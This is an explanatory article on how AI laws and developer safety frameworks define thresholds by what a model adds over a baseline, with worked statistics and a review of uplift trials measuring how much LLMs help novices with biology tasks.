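# Counterfactual triggers in AI rules: regulating by what a system displaces or causes

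## What a counterfactual trigger is

Most laws and company policies on artificial intelligence contain a trigger, a condition that brings a legal or voluntary duty into force. A counterfactual trigger depends on the difference a system makes compared with a world without it. An example is a rule that applies if AI caused a company's layoffs. To apply it, a regulator has to know how many of the laid-off workers would have kept their jobs if the company had never bought the AI, which no one can observe. Some other triggers depend on things a regulator can count, such as calculations, correct answers or people out of work. For instance, a rule might apply if a model's training took more than 10^26 calculations, if the model passes a test of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, or if unemployment rises above 5%.

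### Four kinds of trigger

Legislators usually write a trigger as a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value and gives entities that surpass the value more scrutiny than the rest. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important" and face closer supervision. The four rules above all fit this definition but use different quantities.

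A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A California statute now in force, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The main argument for FLOP limits is that training compute is easy to measure, and a company can estimate it before training starts. The main objection is that it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

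A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several attempts to write one into law. The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024 covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could in 2024. The governor later vetoed the bill. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge by indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

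Outcome triggers depend on an observed total, whatever caused it. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), comes close to the 5% rule. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text or data) their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise with unemployment above that level, so crossing 5% would raise the tax rather than start it. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the rate follows U-4, an official measure that adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz has planned a similar trigger, an automatic government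 response if unemployment stays above 5.5% for two quarters.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents the tax bill as protection from mass unemployment caused by AI, but an oil shock or a banking crisis would raise the unemployment rate just as well. A counterfactual trigger would tie the duty to the cause, and the New York legislature is considering one. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) would put a 2% surcharge on the business income of certain corporations, including those with more than a set number of employees "displaced by artificial intelligence". Displacement means the loss of jobs or tasks that workers would have kept without the technology, so the word "displaced" makes the trigger counterfactual.

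Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds differently, by whether they measure something about the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact. Compute falls under cost and test results under the model. Outcome and counterfactual triggers would both fall under impact, which hides the differences between them. Their example of an impact threshold is a model's number of commercial users, which doesn't measure what the model displaces or causes. A model might have fifty million users and displace nobody, or have one user who could not have built a weapon without it.

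Real rules mix these kinds of trigger, often within a sentence or two. SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers, and adds annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties. But the definition of "catastrophic risk", the danger those developers must manage, depends on a counterfactual. It covers a foreseeable risk that the model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots). So a developer that meets the compute threshold still has to compare what its model gives people with what they could get elsewhere. New York's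 RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill use the same pairing of compute and revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The mixture also appears in rules that look like pure capability tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, covered models that perform well at dangerous tasks, and its leading example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make weapons of mass destruction. Judging whether a model lowers a barrier requires knowing how high the barrier was before. Even the AI tax bill has a counterfactual clause. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, must pay the tax itself when it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs".

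### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians express this in a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. For any unit that a system might affect, such as a person, a firm or a national economy, Y(1) is the unit's outcome with the system and Y(0) is its outcome without it. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and the system's effect on the unit is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

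Only one of these outcomes occurs for each unit. If a student tries to culture a virus with a chatbot's help, Y(1) is whether the student succeeds. Y(0) is the result the same student would have had in the same week without the chatbot. Having the student try again later without the chatbot does not recover Y(0), because the student has learned from the first attempt. The same problem arises for a firm that has already bought the software and for a harm that has already happened. Better record-keeping cannot solve it, because the missing outcome never occurred.

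In this notation, an outcome trigger compares Y(1) with a threshold, while a counterfactual trigger compares Y(1) − Y(0) with a threshold. The two can give different results. An outcome trigger set at 5% unemployment fires if unemployment is 5.4% and would have been 5.3% without AI, even though AI added only 0.1 percentage points. It does not fire if unemployment is 4.8% and would have been 3.9% without AI, even though AI added 0.9 points.

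Nobody can see Y(0) for the people who used a system, so researchers estimate it from a control group of people who did not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. They seldom are when people choose for themselves, because those who choose to use a model may be more skilled or more desperate than those who don't. Random assignment, such as by coin toss, ensures that skill, motivation and all unmeasured traits differ between the groups only by chance. The control group's average can then stand in for the average Y(0) of the people who had the model.

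### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people attempt a difficult laboratory task. Half, chosen at random, work with a model, and the other half use the tools they would otherwise have had, such as a search engine. Eight people succeed with the model and four without it.

The result is commonly stated as a difference or as a relative risk. The difference is 8% minus 4%, or 4 percentage points. The relative risk is the rate of an outcome with the system divided by the rate without it, which here is 8% over 4%, or 2. Both measure uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with a model compared with the baseline tools. They can leave very different impressions, because a relative risk of 2 could also describe a model that raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, or from one in a million to two in a million.

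A rule that does not specify the measure leaves much to interpretation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which findings about a model require which safeguards. It recommends that developers of models with weapons-relevant skills argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using them. This wording leaves unclear whether doubling a tiny probability would count as significant, though it might if the harm is large enough.

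Luck also affects the result. With only eight successes against four, a rerun of the trial could easily produce six against five. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated trials, would produce ranges containing the true value about 95% of the time. Here the interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +11 points, and the interval for the relative risk from about 0.6 to 6.4. The data are consistent with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that adds ten points to their chances. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would shrink to between about 2 and 6 points, and a regulator could say with some confidence that the model helps. The small trial shows very little either way, so it can't establish that the model is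 harmless. A rule that treats "no significant effect" as "no effect" will let through many models that nobody tested properly.

### Average effects and single causes

Even a perfect trial would give only an average. Suppose it correctly found that 8 of every 100 people succeed with the model and 4 would succeed without it. If one of the 8 has now done something terrible, these rates cannot show whether the model caused it.

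If the model never hinders anyone, the 4 people who would have managed alone are among the 8 who succeeded with it, and the model made the difference for the other 4. The chance that it made the difference for this person is then 50%. But models also give bad advice. If the 4 who would have managed alone all followed a wrong instruction and failed, then the 8 who succeeded all needed the model, and the chance is 100%. The trial results are 8 against 4 in both cases, so they can only place the chance between 50% and 100%, and adding more participants will not narrow that range. To narrow it, an investigator needs facts about the individual, such as what the person already knew, what the chat logs contain, and whether the crucial step came from the model.

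An average also describes only the group it was measured on. The 4-point gain might come entirely from participants with biology degrees, in which case it would be a poor guide to how much the model helps anyone else. This matters for triggers based on the effect on a particular group, such as Anthropic's, which refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds".

Jobs raise a further difficulty, because the simple version of the method assumes that one firm's outcome does not depend on whether other firms have the system, which is often false. A company that adopts AI may cut its prices and win customers from a rival without AI, which then lays off staff. A comparison of the two firms would count those layoffs as what happens without AI, even though AI caused them. The method is even harder to apply to a whole economy, which has no rival without AI to serve as a control.

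### Before release and after harm

Some triggers apply before a developer releases a model, and others apply after a harm has occurred. Before release, both potential outcomes are forecasts. A developer can run a trial, but the participants are supervised volunteers standing in for unknown attackers. The average effect is the right measure at this stage because the decision concerns everyone who might use the model. After a harm, the outcome with the model, Y(1), is known, and only the outcome without it, Y(0), is missing. The average effect is then of limited use because the duty depends on what caused one event.

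Timing also limits which duties can be attached to a trigger. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when a quantity can first be measured its "determination time", and they note that a developer can hardly adopt safeguards for training data if it learns only after deployment that a threshold applies to it. A trigger that depends on proof of harm can support reporting, compensation or penalties, but it can make developers more careful during training only if they fear the later consequences.

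SB 53 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk before a model's release and after an incident. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. If a catastrophic risk later materializes and causes harm, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Both duties rely on the phrase "materially contribute." Before release, the developer has to apply it as a forecast about many possible users, and afterwards as a finding about one incident, but nothing in the statute indicates that these call for different evidence. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research likewise counts both expected and observed speed-ups.

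The counterfactual triggers now in use or under debate concern four effects: dangerous skills, faster AI research, lost jobs and harm. The table gives one existing rule for each. The National Law Review describes the jobs rule, under which New York employers who give notice of mass layoffs must state whether technology contributed.

| Effect | Rule | Difference the system must make | Duty that follows |
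|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills | Anthropic's scaling policy (voluntary) | A well-funded team could make a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | Extend existing misuse protections to more uses of the model |
| Faster AI research | Anthropic's scaling policy (voluntary) | AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research | Tighter security, full logging of AI development, outside review |
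| Jobs | New York's layoff notice form, per the National Law Review | "Technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs | Name the technology |
| Harm | California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy | The model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Report the incident within 15 days |

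## Choosing the baseline: compared with what?

The choice of baseline can decide, before a trial begins, whether a rule will cover a model. In the hypothetical trial above, 8% of people succeeded with the model and 4% with a search engine, a relative risk of 2. Suppose the researchers had added a group with only the tools of 2021, in which 2% succeeded, and a group with a rival company's chatbot, in which 8% succeeded. The model's relative risk would be 4 against the tools of 2021 and 1 against the rival's chatbot. A rule that covers any model that at least doubles the success rate would cover this one if the regulator chose the 2021 tools or the search engine as the baseline, but not if it chose the rival's chatbot.

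AI rules use three main kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline is whatever people could use at a set date, such as 2021. A rolling baseline is whatever people can use today, including other AI models. A no-AI baseline is also updated over time but excludes AI, so it includes new textbooks and cheaper laboratory equipment but not chatbots.

### How safety frameworks word the comparison

Developers have written explicit baselines for biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the frameworks of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found that they share a basic threshold. A model crosses it if the model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. The companies define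 those resources differently.

The baseline for the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fixed at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model crosses the threshold if, compared with that baseline, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline consists of search engines, manuals and early language models that few people used.

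In 2026, OpenAI repeated this threshold as the second of three tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. The tier below covers models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, with no date given for that baseline. If public information has improved enough since 2021, a model could add little to what is public now but a good deal to what was available then. It would fit both tiers, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

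Amazon used a rolling baseline as of May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Its threshold was "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Open-weight models presumably count as publicly available tools, so every capable one released by another company would make Amazon's threshold harder to reach.

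Google DeepMind's threshold at the same date named no baseline. It covered a model that could significantly assist an actor with few resources, "resulting in a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", but left the company to decide what to measure the increase from. Google DeepMind (2025) has since sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the new version adds "tracked" levels that trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

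Under Meta's earlier framework, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, a worked-out path to catastrophe. In 2026, Meta changed the main test in version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, to whether the model would "substantially contribute to" a scenario. Meta defines a substantial contributor as a material factor in the outcome and a unique enabler as "an essential controlling factor". The difference matters most when several companies have similar models. If two models could each guide a small group through the same work, neither is essential, so neither uniquely enables the attack, but both could still be material factors. In the same revision, however, Meta loosened its response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

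Meta's document also uses two baselines. Its framework covers only catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which is a no-AI baseline. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has existing resources, including existing AI models. Meta could therefore include a threat because AI makes it possible, then find little uplift from its own model because the control group had AI too.

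Anthropic's framework as of May 2025 compared what attackers could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". The current policy has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and the one for known weapons no longer names a baseline. In April 2026, the threshold for novel weapons also had no baseline. It covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote it in May to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new threshold covers models that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the July version, Anthropic explains "otherwise" in a footnote, giving the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The May rewrite also lowered the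 required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

| Developer and date of wording | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lets novices create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Nothing specified |
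| Meta, April 2026 | Substantially contributes to a threat scenario | No general-purpose AI when choosing threats; existing tools and AI models in uplift studies |
| Anthropic, known weapons, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, July 2026 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

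Even a precise baseline doesn't settle how large the difference must be. The Frontier Model Forum noted that every member qualified uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and that none of these words has an agreed meaning. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still uses "significant capability uplift". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

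These gaps make the companies' announcements hard to compare. In its safety report *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it would treat the product, released in 2025, as High in biology although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. A year later, Google DeepMind vice president Helen King said Google had not yet reached its critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Readers can't tell from these two statements alone whether Google's models are less useful to an attacker or whether Google has a higher threshold, a more demanding baseline or a lower tolerance for precautionary labels.

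### Information that is already public

SB 53 sets its baseline by excluding information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. The rationale is that if a library book contains the same instructions, making the developer guard against its model's version would protect nobody.

The words "other than a foundation model" set a no-AI baseline. The statute defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general purpose and adaptability, with no minimum size, so neither another company's chatbot nor a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop counts as a public source. A developer therefore cannot defend its model by showing that other foundation models give the same answer. The exclusion prevents the kind of drift that Amazon's wording allows.

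SB 53's forerunner, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a model covered by the bill. Because the bill covered only very large models, a smaller model's answers could count as public. If a small open-weight model could explain how to stabilize a toxin and no website did, a large developer whose model gave the same explanation could have cited the small model under SB 1047 to argue that the harm was excluded, but could not make that argument under SB 53.

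The baseline in SB 53's exclusion leaves out AI in principle, but AI output posted on the open web can still become part of it. Someone can ask a chatbot for an explanation and post the answer on a website. The website is not a foundation model, so the information is now public from another source, and the exclusion arguably applies to every model that gives it afterwards. The statute does not set the date on which a developer has to check what is public.

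The exclusion also covers only information, and a chatbot may help in other ways. The steps of a laboratory procedure might be spread across forty papers, with contradictions that only a specialist would notice. A model can gather the steps, resolve the contradictions and work out why the user's attempt failed. Whether the forty papers contain that help "in a substantially similar form" is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its compliance framework. Gathering public information within a field is an example of the lowest tier, while accurate troubleshooting that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet is an example of the next tier.

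### The argument for marginal risk

These exclusions are one version of a general argument about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other tools and models already pose. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the argument in a 2024 paper on open-weight models. They proposed that anyone assessing a misuse threat should first describe the threat, then work out how much risk exists without the open models and how well existing defenses handle it. The assessor should look for evidence of added risk only after that, then ask how hard it would be to defend against and state the assumptions. Kapoor and his colleagues found that much of the research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. For example, researchers might show that a model can write a convincing scam email but not check whether scammers had trouble writing one before.

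The argument for counting only the risk a model adds is that restricting the model can prevent only harm that would not have happened without it. If a model adds nothing to what an attacker already has, restricting it hinders students and vaccine researchers without hindering the attacker. A rule based on total risk would also penalize a developer for risks that come from the internet or from the price of laboratory equipment.

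The main objection arises when regulators repeat the comparison for each new model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "shifting goalpost" in which, as everyone's tools improve, each new model's relative impact can stay constant or even shrink while its absolute capabilities become dangerous.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that 2% of attempts at a dangerous task succeed before any AI model is available. Five models then come out one after another, and each multiplies the success rate by 1.5. Safeguards become mandatory if a model's relative risk reaches 2. Over the same period, ordinary tools also improve, so the success rate without AI rises from 2% to 3%. The last three columns show each model's relative risk under the three baselines.

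| Model | Success with the model | Success with current non-AI tools | Rolling (previous model) | Fixed (the original 2%) | No-AI (current non-AI tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10.1% | 2.8% | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 15.2% | 3.0% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

With the fixed baseline the second model triggers the safeguards, and with the no-AI baseline the third does. With the rolling baseline no model ever does, although the success rate has risen from 2% to about 15%. Successive relative risks multiply, so five increases of 1.5 times multiply the rate by about 7.6. Under a limit of 2 on each step, five models that each fell just short of doubling the rate would together multiply it by almost 32, from 2% to nearly 64%.

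A limit in percentage points catches some of this drift. If the limit were 3 points, the fourth model would exceed it even when compared with the third, because the rate rises from 6.8% to 10.1%. But ten smaller releases could produce the same total increase with no step larger than 2.8 points. Frequent releases weaken any limit on individual steps, whether or not the developer intends it.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the rolling comparison is still the right one for a decision about the fifth model, because blocking it would leave the success rate at 10%, not return it to 2%. That reply is strong if the first four models are open-weight, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It is much weaker if the same developer made the fourth model and hosts it, because the developer could withdraw that model or add safeguards. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk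 analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company can avoid the risks posed by models it hosts itself, so its baseline should exclude them.

One way to limit the drift is to measure from the last full review instead of the last release. Meta does this for some of its risk reports. A large increase in computing resources since the last version that had a report calls for a new one, so several small updates can together trigger a report. But each report resets the count, so this method ensures that someone looks at the accumulated change but does not cap the total.

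### When a rival would release it anyway

The replacement argument extends the rolling baseline to models that don't exist yet. A developer reasons that holding a model back would prevent nothing, because a competitor would soon release one just as capable.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model that would raise the success rate from 2% to 15%. If A holds back, B releases its model and the rate reaches 15% anyway, so A's marginal risk is zero. By the same reasoning, B's is also zero. Yet together they add 13 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, and a rule that tested each company's marginal risk separately would never apply to either.

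In practice, the argument is usually less certain. If there is an 80% chance that B will release, A's expected contribution is 20% of 13 points, or 2.6 points, which might well be enough to justify a safeguard. If B is six months behind, A's restraint gives governments six months to prepare. A can also influence B's decision, since a company that sees its competitor waiting may feel less pressure to hurry. Finally, A is the one forecasting whether B will release, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

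Anthropic gave the replacement argument as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the unconditional commitments include protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters on dangerous requests and controls on access.

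Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead in other cases. But if it judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic cannot rely on marginal risk if it has a model that can dramatically speed up research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then commits to delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead.

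OpenAI's clause is more direct. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

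That last condition would keep two companies that each promised to stay more protective than the other from taking turns loosening their safeguards. But if a third company had no safeguards, both could reduce theirs to almost nothing, because the condition doesn't set how much more protective they must be. The main protection is then the judgment about overall risk, which is also a marginal-risk test that OpenAI applies to itself. Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company how much this mattered.

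OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a rolling one to decide which safeguards it needs. A model can cross the threshold because it goes well beyond the tools of 2021, then ship with weaker safeguards because a competitor has already done so.

### The cost of each baseline

A fixed baseline prevents drift, but it becomes outdated. Researchers who want a control group with only the tools of 2021 have to recreate those conditions, which is difficult now that search engines show AI-written summaries and many volunteers have learned from chatbots. Over time, the measured effect of AI also comes to include progress from other sources. In the example above, the fifth model's relative risk against the fixed baseline is 7.6, but it falls to 5.1 once the improvement in ordinary tools is removed. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a fixed year may prove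 too inflexible in the long run because the risk from everything else changes too.

A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once most of them exceed it. Suppose a small company releases a sixth model with a 9% success rate, below the fifth model's 15%. Its relative risk is 4.5 against the original 2%, so the company faces the full set of duties even though its model adds nothing to what the fifth already provides.

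A no-AI baseline has the same weakness, since 9% is still about three times what people achieve without AI. It is a good way to measure what AI as a whole has contributed, separately from other progress. But it requires a control group that works without AI, which becomes harder to arrange as companies build AI into search engines, word processors and laboratory software.

The rolling baseline is the easiest to test, because the control group can use whatever its members would use anyway. It is also the only baseline that would exempt the sixth model, but that exemption could be a mistake. If the fifth model refuses dangerous requests and the sixth does not, the sixth gives attackers help they could not get from the fifth. The comparison should be with what attackers can actually obtain, so a rolling baseline should include other companies' models with their safeguards on, unless users can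 easily remove them. One developer's result then depends on the strength of another's safeguards, which it may be unable to test.

Any of the three baselines needs more than a date or a list of tools, because a novice with a year could do far more than a novice with a week using the same search engine. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's threshold came closest to a full specification. It described attackers who start with no specialized expertise and have funding, up to a year to work, and the online resources of 2023. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons keeps only the description of the attacker.

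## Measuring uplift in dangerous skills

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers they have in mind, give half of them a model and the other half only the baseline tools, and count how many in each half complete a task. People with models have done far better than people without them on computer-based problems, but in the largest laboratory trial the two groups did about equally well. A rule that relied on computer-based tests could therefore cover a model that a rule based on laboratory trials would leave out.

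### How a trial works

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, help beginners with the practical skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the eight-week laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, using low-risk materials.

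The researchers recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with LLMs and 76 to a group with only the internet. The random numbers came from a public source at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw to get a more convenient split.

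The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on every device. The other group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The internet group serves as a no-AI baseline set in 2025, four years later than the one in OpenAI's framework.

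Both groups had the same equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how to achieve it, and allowed unlimited attempts. Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who scored them did not know whose work they were judging. The participants knew which group they were in, because the researchers could not hide from them whether they had a chatbot.

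After the sessions ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. The people who made that decision were still blinded to who had used a model, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favor one group.

The team compared the groups on an outcome it had registered before the trial began. Without that commitment, researchers who measure twenty outcomes can report only the one that happens to differ. The team also counted as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could have made the groups less comparable, for example if frustrated participants were more likely to quit in one group than in the other.

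### The laboratory results

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table shows the success rates from the team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, alongside the relative risks from the paper.

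| Task | With models | Internet only | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

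None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the main outcome is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The strongest sign of an effect is in cell growing. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the team used a one-sided test, which checks only whether models help and so makes significance easier to reach. The team also ran the test on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The result suggests that the models helped, but it would be a weak basis for a legal finding.

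Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that access to LLMs multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The main assumption is that LLM access has similar effects on different tasks, so that results on the easier tasks are evidence about the harder ones. The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that LLM access helped at all.

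A rule that applied when a model tripled novices' success would probably not have covered the models of mid-2025, because 3 lies above the interval. A rule that applied at a doubling may or may not have covered them, because 2 lies inside the interval.

Success rates also leave out partial progress. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether an attacker with more time would turn this faster progress into a finished product or get stuck at the same last step as everyone else.

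An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also tested hands-on work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein fragment, some with the internet alone and some with OpenAI's o1 model as well. The model seemed to help a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With ten people split evenly, even four successes against one could plausibly be due to chance. The pilot was mainly useful for learning how to run such a study.

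### Results on screen and on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked on problems at a computer. The problems came from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with LLMs scored 28%, novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts without LLMs scored 22%. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

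The headline result is that LLMs made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure rather than successes per attempt. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a relative risk of about 3.4. A rule that applied when a model quadrupled success would cover these models if it used the odds ratio but not if it used the relative risk. The two measures are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes more common.

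The design was also looser than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding and other long tasks, usually one task each. Alternating controls for differences between people, because each person serves as their own control. But with only ten people, the results are better evidence of how LLMs affect answers to these questions than of how much different novices gain from LLMs.

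Companies have often tested written plans, which fall between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In its 2025 evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had novices write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the novices showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. Estimated uplift thus helped trigger real, though voluntary, duties. Some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

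### Why the results differ

The laboratory result surprised most people who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with LLMs. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% for the internet and 40% for LLMs.

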